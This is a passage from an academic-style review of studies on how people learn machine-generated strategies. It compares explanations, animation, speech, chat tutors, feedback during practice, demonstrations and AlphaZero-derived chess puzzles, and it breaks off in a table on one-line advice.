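When the same model chooses a move and explains it, the explanation may reflect the choice. Parfenova (2026) tested this in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* by removing the names of moves from explanations and asking a model to identify the move each one described. If an explanation contains the reason for the move, a reader should often be able to identify the move from it.

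GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves from about 39% of its explanations, while two other models recovered fewer than 10%. In a smaller test with 50 puzzles, adding the explanation to the position helped these two models only slightly. They recovered 68% and 74% when the explanations named the moves, so most of what these explanations conveyed about a move was its name.

This evidence is only suggestive. The two readers were weak at chess, and without the move names they often failed to produce a usable answer. A strong human player might get more from the same text. The method also can't show how a model chose its move, because an explanation could make the move easy to guess even if the model invented the reason afterwards.

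Parfenova also found that irrelevant explanations can reduce accuracy. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the position, but in only 26% when also given a brief explanation from a different puzzle. Nobody tested this on people, but irrelevant explanations could easily mislead beginners too.

Familiar chess vocabulary was a poor guide to quality. In rook endings, explanations that used the expected terms were easier to match to the model's move than those that didn't (52% versus 40%), but the move was correct less often (9% versus 14%).

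Evidence from outside chess is more encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict how a model would answer variations on general-knowledge questions. Both predicted better after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer, although how much they improved depended on how the researchers wrote the variations. An explanation can therefore contain some information about a model's behaviour even if it omits part of the process behind it. But predicting a model's answers is a different skill from solving problems without help.

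### A model that plays well and explains itself

Most language models play chess far worse than the engines they try to explain. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a model meant to close this gap by combining a small language model with a strong chess network. The researchers first trained QUEEN to answer questions about board positions, such as which pieces attack a given square, and then trained it on explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol. Next, QUEEN explained many positions and the positions that could follow from them, another model merged these explanations into fuller ones, and the researchers trained QUEEN on the results. They repeated this cycle seven times, and QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below that of a typical grandmaster.

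QUEEN's explanations did not improve as much as its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts accurately and itself 3.61, although QUEEN's chess rating was more than 600 points higher. Part of that gap may come from the judge favoring its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues also think their method can pass on mistaken descriptions from one round of training to the next.

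QUEEN's predicted continuations can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. On tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. In nearly a quarter of puzzles, and about 30% of ordinary positions, a learner would therefore get a good move supported by a flawed line, and could learn something false by studying that line.

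The researchers tested whether QUEEN simply takes its move from the chess network and makes up a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network's first choice 53.8% of the time. This rules out simple copying in those cases, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the move, because QUEEN could have chosen it for reasons it left out. The study did not involve human learners.

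### Reasons that are too long to use

An explanation can be accurate and faithful but useless to someone who has to remember it. In the LENS trial, the expert's text used 38 words to explain how to choose a circuit test. Learners had to note the sizes of the two groups for every possible test and "choose the test, for which the smaller group is largest". The LENS version used about 320 words, introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and repeatedly advised learners to balance the groups.

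Some of this length came from the researchers' instructions to the model, which were to invent a name for every relevant program and to avoid analogies and comparisons. The researchers then asked the judges to consider depth and level of detail, which probably favoured longer answers. A designer could change both the instructions and the judging criteria without a better model.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the long text overwhelmed learners, which fits their idea of a cognitive window. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the evidence that short text did better comes from the small subgroup of good starters, and the texts differed in more than length. One of the LENS texts seems to have reversed the flow of power. A fairer test would compare a correct LENS text with the same text cut to 40 words.

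Shortening an explanation can remove instructions the player needs when a strategy has many branches. In one of Cui and colleagues' puzzles, adding more of the opponent's replies increased the tree from 3 moves to 11, but the description only doubled in length, partly because it contained less unnecessary narration. In longer puzzles, the models sometimes left out whole branches, so a player whose opponent chose one of those had no instructions.

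One of the book's solutions for the students explained in about 20 words that White can give up the queen because a knight fork will win it back. The version by o3 was about three times as long and included White's answers to other replies. Students did slightly better with o3's texts against the expected reply, but not when they faced three replies, even though o3 was given all three when it wrote the texts. Perhaps players can adapt to different replies more easily if they understand the fork than if they have to find the right answer in a list. The difference is too small to show this, and the students always had the text in front of them. Testing students without the text on new puzzles that use the same fork would be more informative.

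## Animation, text, speech and chat compared

A tutor can explain a strategy in text or speech, animate the moves, or let the learner ask questions. Each format should be good at teaching a different part of the strategy, as the white-cross example from ALLURE (D', F', R, F) illustrates.

An animation shows where the edge piece goes at each turn, which is tedious to describe in words, but it passes quickly. To understand the final F, the learner has to remember or rewind to the F' two turns earlier, which it undoes. Written text keeps both turns on the page, where the learner can reread them. Text is also better for stating when to use the moves, because an animation of one cube doesn't show which features of that cube matter. Learners can watch the cube while listening to speech, but speech passes as quickly as animation. In a chat, learners can get answers to their own questions, such as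 why F' has to come before R, if they know what to ask.

A task's cognitive load is the demand it places on working memory. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner following an unfamiliar sequence has little capacity to spare. Adding a second format may reduce the load if each format is used for what it conveys well, or increase it if the learner has to keep matching one to the other. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which novices with several views of a program often looked at only one unless something guided them to the others.

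Aids that help novices can hinder more advanced learners, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already has a working method must either ignore the explanation or spend effort reconciling the two. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* describes an example from the building game Minecraft. Novices did better when an AI assistant displayed what it was doing, but not when it displayed its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. A class that mixes beginners and experts could therefore show no average effect even if the format affected both groups.

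### Animation and text in two programming courses

Noviello and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison of animation and text in 2025, in introductory programming courses at Delft and Toronto. They randomly assigned students to watch narrated animations or read step-by-step text about the same code. The students were learning ordinary course content, not a machine-generated strategy.

In the animations, a highlight moved through the code line by line while a picture beside it illustrated an analogy. For while-loops, which repeat an instruction as long as a condition holds, the picture showed someone searching boxes for a bunny. An AI system produced the scripts and animations, and one of the researchers edited them lightly. After each explanation, students completed a programming task worth 80% of the score and answered two multiple-choice questions worth 10% each.

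| Topic | Delft: students | Delft: advantage of animation (points) | Toronto: students | Toronto: advantage of animation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While-loops | 138 | 8.2 | 927 | −0.1 |
| Lists | 99 | 1.3 | not included | not included |
| Lookup tables | 52 | 5.8 | not included | not included |
| Reading files | 34 | 4.3 | 764 | −0.8 |
| Writing files | 20 | 7.9 | 416 | 2.7 |
| All topics | 151 | 5.4 | 961 | 0.2 |

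In Delft, animations raised immediate scores by 5.4 points overall (p = 0.017 after adjusting for multiple tests). While-loops were the only individual topic with a significant difference. In Toronto, the overall difference was 0.2 points.

The gap between the courses is probably not due to chance. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 2 to 9 points in Delft and −0.9 to 1.3 in Toronto. Noviello and colleagues suggest that Delft's programming language, Java, is harder for beginners than Toronto's Python, which would leave more for an animation to clarify. They also point out that Delft's students volunteered and could win a gift card, whereas Toronto's had to take part and some may have paid little attention. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study can't separate them.

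The researchers also argue that animation is especially useful for loops, because students have to reason about changes they can't see. The Toronto result is strong evidence against this as a general rule, since more than 900 students there learned about while-loops and the difference was practically zero.

It's also unclear whether movement produced the benefit in Delft. Noviello and colleagues say that only the presentation differed, but their description of the text mentions no analogy, so the bunny analogy may have helped more than the movement did.

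Neither course showed an effect on the final exam, which covered the same topics. The published table lists the exam figures in the same column as the point differences, but they appear to be F statistics, not points. Converting the Toronto figure for while-loops gives a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, and the sample is large enough to make a lasting benefit above 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. Delft's exam comparison, with 135 students, could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation. The effect of a few minutes of animation would have had to be unusually large to show up after weeks of lectures and labs that everyone attended.

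The students' own ratings don't support the idea that animations reduce cognitive load. The two formats received nearly identical ratings in Delft. Students in Toronto rated the load slightly lower with animations, but the difference wasn't significant.

In an exploratory analysis, Noviello and colleagues grouped the Toronto students by the engagement they reported at the end of the course. Animations helped both the least engaged and the most engaged students, while those in the middle did slightly better with text. The researchers compare this to expertise reversal, but that effect should hurt the strongest learners most, and engagement isn't expertise. The grouping is also questionable because the animations raised one of the engagement measures used to form the groups. When a treatment changes which group people end up in, comparisons within the groups are no longer properly randomized.

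### Video and summaries of a machine's strategy

In two studies of machine-generated strategies, material that people could reread had better results than moving images. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) trained programs to navigate small grid worlds. In one world, the task was to find a key and unlock a door. One program could see half the room, another could see only a 3 × 3 patch, and a third moved at random. A language model wrote a summary of each program's behaviour from a log of 50 attempts. Other summaries were video clips of selected moments.

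People preferred the text to the clips and did at least as well with it at identifying which program a summary described. Someone watching clips has to find the pattern in them, but the text states it. This is an advantage for text, though it also means the two groups received different information. A video with good commentary might have done just as well.

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) studied teams of robots that had learned to work together. They summarised the robots' behaviour in small charts showing which robots did which job, in order. In one example, a drone and a ground vehicle rescue a victim, two ground vehicles clear an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire. They compared these charts with an animation of the robots at work. Their explanations also included written answers to questions such as when a robot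 does a particular job. People answered questions about the robots' behaviour more accurately with the researchers' explanations.

These studies suggest that text and charts help people find out what a machine does. The participants didn't have to unlock the door or direct the robots themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about teaching. A person solving a cube needs to know the order of moves, which a chart could show, but also has to recognize positions and turn the right face in the right direction. An animation might help more with those skills.

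### A teammate that speaks

Speech should be most useful when the learner is busy looking at something else. The cooking-game study (August 2026) tested this with an AI partner that had learned to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by delivering soup. Some players got messages such as "I'm going to pick up an onion" in a bar at the bottom of the screen, some heard the same messages spoken, and some got none. Everyone played four 80-second rounds.

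| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Estimated score in round 1 | 118 | 101 | 99 |
| Estimated score in round 4 | 132 | 125 | 133 |
| Felt bond with the partner (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Average scores with text and speech were close (p = 0.745). Players who heard the messages improved fastest, but improvement did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.151). With only 10 to 14 players in each group, their faster improvement is at most a suggestive trend.

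The estimated scores in the table come from drawing a straight line through each group's average, with the group's rate of improvement as the slope. These estimates make the trend look less promising. Players who heard speech seem to have started about 19 points behind those who got no messages and then caught up. The messages may have distracted them at first, or the group may have had weaker players by chance. A longer experiment could show whether they would have overtaken the others.

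The text group's result is also hard to interpret because several of its players didn't notice the messages until later rounds. One was concentrating on the middle of the screen and saw them only in the last round. This supports using speech in a fast game, but it also means the study partly compared messages people noticed with messages they missed. A learner with a cube can stop and read, so speech may not have the same advantage there.

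Speech also had a drawback. Players who heard the partner felt less of a bond with it than players in either of the other groups, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers attribute this to the partner choosing its next task afresh many times a second, which meant it could announce one task and then do another. People expect a teammate who speaks to do what it says, and a change of plan is easier to notice when the original plan was spoken aloud. A tutor that read out a solver's next move would have the same problem if the solver kept changing its planned move, but a fixed solution to a cube would avoid it.

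All the scores came from games with the AI partner present, so they measure teamwork. The researchers did not test whether players had learned a strategy they could use alone or with another partner.

### Two kinds of picture, and what people do with them

Researchers were looking for the best format well before language models could write explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training studied a program playing a simple strategy game. The program controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. One group of participants saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the program's decision depended on most. A second group saw reward bars, which chart the different kinds of points the program expected from each option. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

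At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's choice before seeing it. At the end, they wrote how they thought the program worked. Only the group given both formats wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given neither. With about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either format alone, so this result doesn't show that both together are better than one.

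*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a later account of the work, reports that reward bars helped more with predictions than saliency maps did. But success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that any group improved over time.

The team then studied how people use explanations by adapting the after-action review, a US Army exercise. People said what they thought should happen before each set of decisions by a program playing a version of StarCraft, then described what had happened and why. People who answered these review questions reported about twice as many problems in the program's reasoning as people who had only the same explanations (13.2 against 6.3), and a larger share of their reports were correct.

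Changing how people used the explanations had a clear effect, whereas changing the format gave unclear results. Finding flaws in a program's play is different from learning to play, but both require people to compare the program's choice with their own. This result fits Gajos and Mamykina's argument that people learn little from explanations they don't think about.

### The case for dialogue

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) uses a student named Kimi to illustrate the problem with fixed explanations. She gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation of how to isolate x. Repeating the steps doesn't help because she misreads which term to isolate first. A good human tutor would notice the pattern, ask what she was thinking and try something else.

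Mathur and Desai argue that researchers should study not just the content of an exchange but also the timing and tone of the answers and what happens when the learner doesn't understand one. Their position paper uses invented scenarios, so it gives reasons to expect a benefit from dialogue but doesn't test for one.

Conversation can also make an unfaithful explanation more convincing by tying it to what the user has said. In one of the scenarios, a travel assistant recommends a destination and says it did so because the user had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. The user is satisfied but can't tell whether the assistant used those facts to choose the destination or added them afterwards. A chatbot in a puzzle tutor could similarly refer to a learner's last mistake while making up the reason for the solver's move.

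The argument also assumes that the AI will behave like a good tutor. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 dialogues in which university volunteers taught mathematics to fifth-grade pupils in China. It compared them with simulated dialogues about the same problems, in which the language model GPT-4o played both tutor and pupil.

| Share of coded moves | AI tutor | Human tutor |
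|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Asking questions | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| Commenting on the pupil's work | 7.5% | 13.6% |

The AI tutor explained five times as often as the human tutors did. Explanations tended to occur alongside replies like "okay" from the pupil, while the human tutors' questions tended to occur alongside factual answers. Some of the difference could come from the simulated pupil, since one that often says "okay" may invite more explaining. The volunteers were also trained in Socratic questioning (leading a pupil to the answer through questions), so ordinary tutors may explain more than they did. The gap in questioning was small, perhaps because the researchers designed the AI tutor to use the Socratic method too.

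### Trials of chat against fixed explanations

In the best test of chat against fixed text, chat helped when the chatbot asked the questions. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for fences, such as 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 for a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. After each of three practice problems, the first group saw only the correct equation. The second also got a fixed written explanation with a diagram. The third got the same material as the second, plus a few sentences from a language model about their own mistake. The fourth chatted with a Socratic tutor.

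In one of these chats, a participant left out the whole side that contained the gate and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed it, then whether the gate took up the whole side. The participant then corrected the equation. The tutor led people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors.

On harder versions of the practised problems, the chat group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups with written explanations (p = 0.048). This difference is barely statistically significant, though the researchers had predicted no benefit and so weren't looking for one. Chat gave no detectable advantage on a related type of fence that people hadn't practised, or on a problem that combined several features.

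Chat also took nearly twice as long as the written explanations, at 13.3 minutes compared with about 7. Learners could have used the extra six minutes for several more practice problems, which might have helped just as much. People who chatted still found the session less draining and less effortful, by 0.38 standard deviations. A longer lesson can evidently feel easier if it comes in small steps, as cognitive load theory would predict.

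The explanations written for each person's mistake did not reliably improve scores over the fixed ones, although the usual argument for chat is that it can respond to the individual learner. With 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and the extra sentences may have given people too much to read. Still, the benefit of chat in this trial seems more likely to have come from having to answer questions than from getting a tailored explanation. That favours the practice view, as does the finding that the three groups that received explanations, including the chat group, did not reliably outscore people who saw only the correct equation (p = 0.094).

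Chat looks less useful when it mainly delivers information. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could view five types of explanation on a tabbed dashboard. Others got the same types through a chatbot with buttons or a GPT-4 chatbot that took typed questions.

According to the paper's abstract, chat improved understanding, but the main tests showed no significant improvement over the dashboard. People who used the GPT-4 version were significantly worse at naming the features that mattered most to the AI system. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 11% of the time, compared with 29% in the dashboard group. The fluent conversation may have persuaded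 them to accept the AI's answers without improving their understanding of the system.

Other results are more favourable. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), two conversational systems helped people understand explanations of a model's predictions better than a baseline did. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) controls for time better than most studies. Two groups chatted about an explanation of an image classifier, while a third reread the explanation for 15 minutes, about as long as the average chat. The researchers conclude that their chatbot improved understanding, but a study with groups of 20 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Understanding why a program labelled a photograph is also quite different from learning a strategy.

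Course studies also give reason for caution. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) doubt that help from a chatbot reliably carries over to independent work. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that AI tutors can improve learning but fluent dialogue isn't enough. Most of that evidence comes from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark.

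As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared chat with fixed text or animation for explaining the same machine-generated strategy. Everyone in ALLURE's pilot had both chat and animation. The result from the fence problems may not transfer easily, because the Socratic tutor had the correct equation and a prewritten explanation. A cube solver can supply the correct moves, but the chatbot would also need a reliable explanation of why they work to ask useful questions. Errors in AI chess commentary suggest that if a language model had to invent that explanation, some of its questions would mislead learners.

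## Learning from demonstrations, practice and short tips

If the practice view is right, people should be able to learn a machine's strategy with very little verbal explanation. Four studies come close to testing this. Learners got feedback on each planning step, copied demonstrations, studied chess positions or read a single line of advice, and their average results improved in every study. It's less clear whether a fuller explanation would have taught them more, because none of the main experiments included one.

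### Feedback on each step of planning

In the planning game of Callaway and colleagues, learners choose a route that takes a spider three steps from the centre of its web to the edge. Before choosing, they can click to uncover rewards, and each click costs $1 of play money. The stakes rise with each step, from a gain or loss of 2 or 4 points at the first location to 4 or 8 at the second and 24 or 48 at the last.

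To find the best strategy, the researchers treated planning itself as a series of decisions. A program considered every state of knowledge a player could be in. It began with the states in which the player had uncovered everything and only had to choose a path, then worked backwards to the start of the game. The tutor based its feedback on the resulting click values.

The best strategy was simple. The player should uncover the final destinations first, stop as soon as one shows +48, and go there without checking the locations on the way. Every click costs $1, but a final destination can reveal anything from −48 to +48, while a first step can reveal only −4 to +4. Once a +48 is found, the two locations leading to it can change the total by at most 12 points. If no destination shows +48, the player should go to the best one, and work backwards from the destinations only to break a tie.

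Learners practised for ten rounds. After a poor click, they had to wait while the tutor highlighted better ones. The wait was two seconds plus an amount proportional to the loss, which the researchers scaled so that moving without any planning led to a 42-second wait. A mistake with half that loss therefore led to a wait of 2 + 20 = 22 seconds.

One comparison group got feedback on its first move, such as "You should have moved left", and had similar waits. This feedback is close to showing people only the correct action. Another group practised without feedback. Everyone then played without help. In the table, 0 is the expected score for choosing paths at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it.

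| Test | People | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 297 | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Flight-planning game, a day later | 248 | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Game with equal stakes at every step | 179 | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Road trip | 710 | 52 | 49 | 44 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment. In the first four, people who got feedback on their planning did significantly better than both other groups. In the original game, they beat the group with feedback on moves by 0.68 standard deviations. They also began with a final destination in 98% of rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups.

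The flight-planning game was a fairly demanding test of near transfer. It had five steps instead of three, information cost three times as much, and the story was about routing a plane between airports. The advantage over feedback on moves was 0.48 standard deviations straight after training and 0.88 a day later. Different people took the two tests, so the increase doesn't mean that learning grew overnight, but there is no sign that it faded. About 16% of people didn't come back on the second day, and the rate was similar in all three groups.

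The road trip tested far transfer. People had to plan a cheap trip ending in any city with an airport, and they looked up hotel prices in a slow, expensive search engine. Prices varied much more in airport cities, so checking the possible endings first was again a good strategy. The advantage of feedback on planning over no feedback fell to 0.18 standard deviations, and its advantage over feedback on moves was not significant. People who had received feedback on planning began their search with an airport city on 46% of trips, compared with 39% in the other two groups.

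Before participants planned the road trip, the researchers asked them all to write down what they had learned and how it might apply. They accept that even this small effect is probably an upper limit on the transfer to expect in real life, where nobody points out the connection.

The best strategy in the game with equal stakes is complicated and has no obvious rule to state. Feedback raised scores by 18 points over practice alone, but people used a strategy resembling the best one only 17% of the time, up from 0.6% without feedback. Practice with good feedback can evidently improve people's decisions even when most of them don't learn the machine's strategy.

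Another experiment, with 417 people, separated the wait from the information about better clicks.

| | No information | Information about better clicks |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76 | 72 |
| Waiting as a penalty | 78 | 88 |

Only the combination of showing people the right step and penalising mistakes with a wait did significantly better than no feedback. Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts matter and that the penalty is especially important, which seems to favour the practice view. But the correction stayed on screen during the wait, so people with penalties had longer to look at it than the one second given to those without. The penalty may have worked partly by giving people time to study the correction, which would make the experiment weaker evidence for the value of penalties.

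### A strategy passed down five generations

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) gave learners no verbal description of the machine's strategy. Their game is a network of 12 points joined by arrows, and each arrow is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400. The player makes ten moves and sees only the arrows leading out of the current point.

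The network has four hidden levels. At the bottom, a player can often go back and forth along arrows worth 200. The arrows worth 400 are all at the top, and a player has to take at least three losses of 50 to get there. In a network that allows the highest scores, the running totals would be:

| After move | Avoiding losses | Taking three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
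| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The better strategy looks worse until the seventh move. Someone who accepts one or two losses and then gives up never sees the gain, so it isn't surprising that people rarely found the strategy. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." A small neural network found it by trial and error in about five minutes, enough time for thousands of practice games.

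The researchers placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a human or a machine. They watched a replay of that player's moves on a network, repeated the moves with corrections, tried the network alone and compared the results. They did this for four networks, then solved four new ones without help. The next generation could learn from those solutions.

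Of the 600 people in human-only populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, later generations scored about 1,840 points on average, compared with about 1,530 in the human-only ones. The gap shrank as people passed the strategy on, but it didn't disappear. It was 405 points in the generation that could learn directly from machines and 229 three generations later.

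Brinkmann and colleagues report that nine of the 15 populations with machines preserved the strategy to the end. That count is generous, because a population needed only one player who averaged more than 2,000 points to qualify. The overall average of 1,840 points is below what a player can earn in a good network without taking any losses, so many people either hadn't learned the strategy or couldn't carry it out reliably.

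Participants also described their approach in writing, although nobody in the next generation saw these descriptions. In populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with fewer than 3% before they watched the demonstrations. In human-only populations the figure stayed near zero, except after the one discovery. So a fair number of people went beyond copying, because they worked out a rule that nobody had told them and could state it afterwards.

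Being able to state the strategy didn't guarantee good play, though. In the first generation of the human-only populations, independent coders judged that seven of 120 people had described something like it. One wrote that you have to lose some points to gain some. None of the seven scored well enough to suggest that they could use the strategy.

This is good evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from demonstrations and practice. It isn't evidence that demonstrations work better than explanations, because people in both kinds of population learned from demonstrations. The populations differed in whether anyone had a good strategy to demonstrate. The study also measured how long a strategy survives in a population, not how long one person remembers it. The typical participant finished in under 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't retest anyone later.

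### When writing the strategy down didn't help

Brinkmann and colleagues tried telling people the strategy while developing the experiment. In the first pilot, people who watched the strategy couldn't repeat it. The second pilot allowed more time and added a written description, and four of ten people could carry out the strategy or describe it. In the third, people alternated between watching and trying, and two of ten partly learned it. The fourth made the written description more prominent, but learning didn't significantly improve.

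Changing the game helped more. In the fifth pilot, which used a simpler version, most people learned the strategy from demonstrations, but some people could now find it without a demonstration. After several more redesigns, the strategy was hard to discover but easy to describe: take a loss whenever one is available. Even then, only nine of 20 people in the last pilot copied it without error.

The pilots are too weak to show that written rules don't work. If four out of ten people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researchers don't report how many people took part in the fourth pilot. If it was also about ten, even an improvement from 40% to 70% would usually have gone undetected. The researchers also changed several things between pilots and didn't randomly assign people to versions with and without the text.

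The failures do show that a written rule did not guarantee success. People may have understood that they should accept losses but not known which ones to take or when to stop. In some versions, players struggled because they had to take an exact number of large losses. This fits the idea of the cognitive window, in which a rule has to be easy to apply as well as short. The final experiment used a much simpler rule but did not test a written version, so nobody knows whether one sentence would have taught it as well as four rounds of watching and copying.

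### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

An early loss that leads to a bigger gain is easy to describe, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess ideas that even they found hard to describe. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* is the published version of their grandmaster study, which first appeared in 2023.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. To find the weights, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a weaker line from the same position. They looked for weights that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

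$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ holds the numbers for the preferred line, and z⁻ holds those for the weaker one. Minimizing the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the idea simple. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap. For example, suppose the preferred position has the numbers (4, 1, 2) and the weaker one has (1, 1, 5). Weights of (1, 0, 0) would be enough, because they give scores of 4 and 1.

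Most of the ideas found in this way were not useful for teaching. The researchers first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked each idea and could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests. For each surviving idea, the researchers searched for other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan, and turned these into puzzles.

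One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas are. The grandmaster brought White's bishop out to the natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, and in one continuation this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses, but the long-term plan that depended on this one was unusual.

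Each grandmaster studied three or four ideas. They first solved four puzzles for each idea unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions with the main lines from its search, and finally solved four new puzzles for each idea. They received no names or descriptions for the ideas. The four grandmasters thanked in the 2023 preprint are Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but their scores are anonymous.

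| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Altogether, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 46% afterwards. Results improved for eight ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. (For the fourth player, the 2025 table lists 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 of 16.)

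This result is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses, an average gain of that size implies an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32, which would make the improvement significant at about p = 0.02 at best. A cruder test that only counts gains and losses gives p = 0.11.

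The larger problem is that nobody did the puzzles without the teaching. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two stages at random, so the later ones shouldn't have been systematically easier, but with only four per idea they could well have been easier by chance. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, the grandmasters may also have started looking for unnatural moves, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't grasped any particular idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for surprising moves all the time.

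The researchers had already used a good check when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. They compared training on examples of one idea with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the specific examples worked better. They could have made the same comparison with the grandmasters by using random positions for half of the ideas. With only four players, this still wouldn't have settled much, but it would have addressed the most plausible alternative explanation.

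The scoring may also have missed some learning. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the last stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one case, a player considered the right pawn advance but rejected it because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to the pawn. This way of weighing a position may be the hardest part to convey through examples.

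The study shows that even top players can improve, and that extraction methods can produce material that experts take seriously. It can't show how much of the improvement came from learning AlphaZero's ideas. It also provides little evidence about beginners, because a grandmaster looking at a line of moves can work out much of the explanation that the researchers left out.

### One line of advice

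Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, did put the machine's advice into words, but used only about four. In their game, the player runs a kitchen that has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. Each burger requires chopping the meat, cooking it and plating it. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything.

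The researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They also trained a neural network to play well and used it to estimate Q*(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. A program then went through the possible tips and asked how much better the recorded games would have been if players had followed each one:

$$\text{value of a tip} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{t} Q^*(s_{i,t},\, a'_{i,t})$$

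The sum covers every decision t in k recorded games. The action a′ is the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and otherwise whatever the person actually did. The method therefore targets the most harmful mistakes, which aren't necessarily the most common ones. For example, a tip that would change ten decisions and save two steps each time is worth 20 steps, while one that would change 30 decisions and save a tenth of a step each time is worth only three.

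For comparison, the researchers also used a simpler program to choose the tip that would make people's actions match expert play most often. People chose a third tip, the one they thought would help future players most. New players then received one of the three tips or none.

| | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
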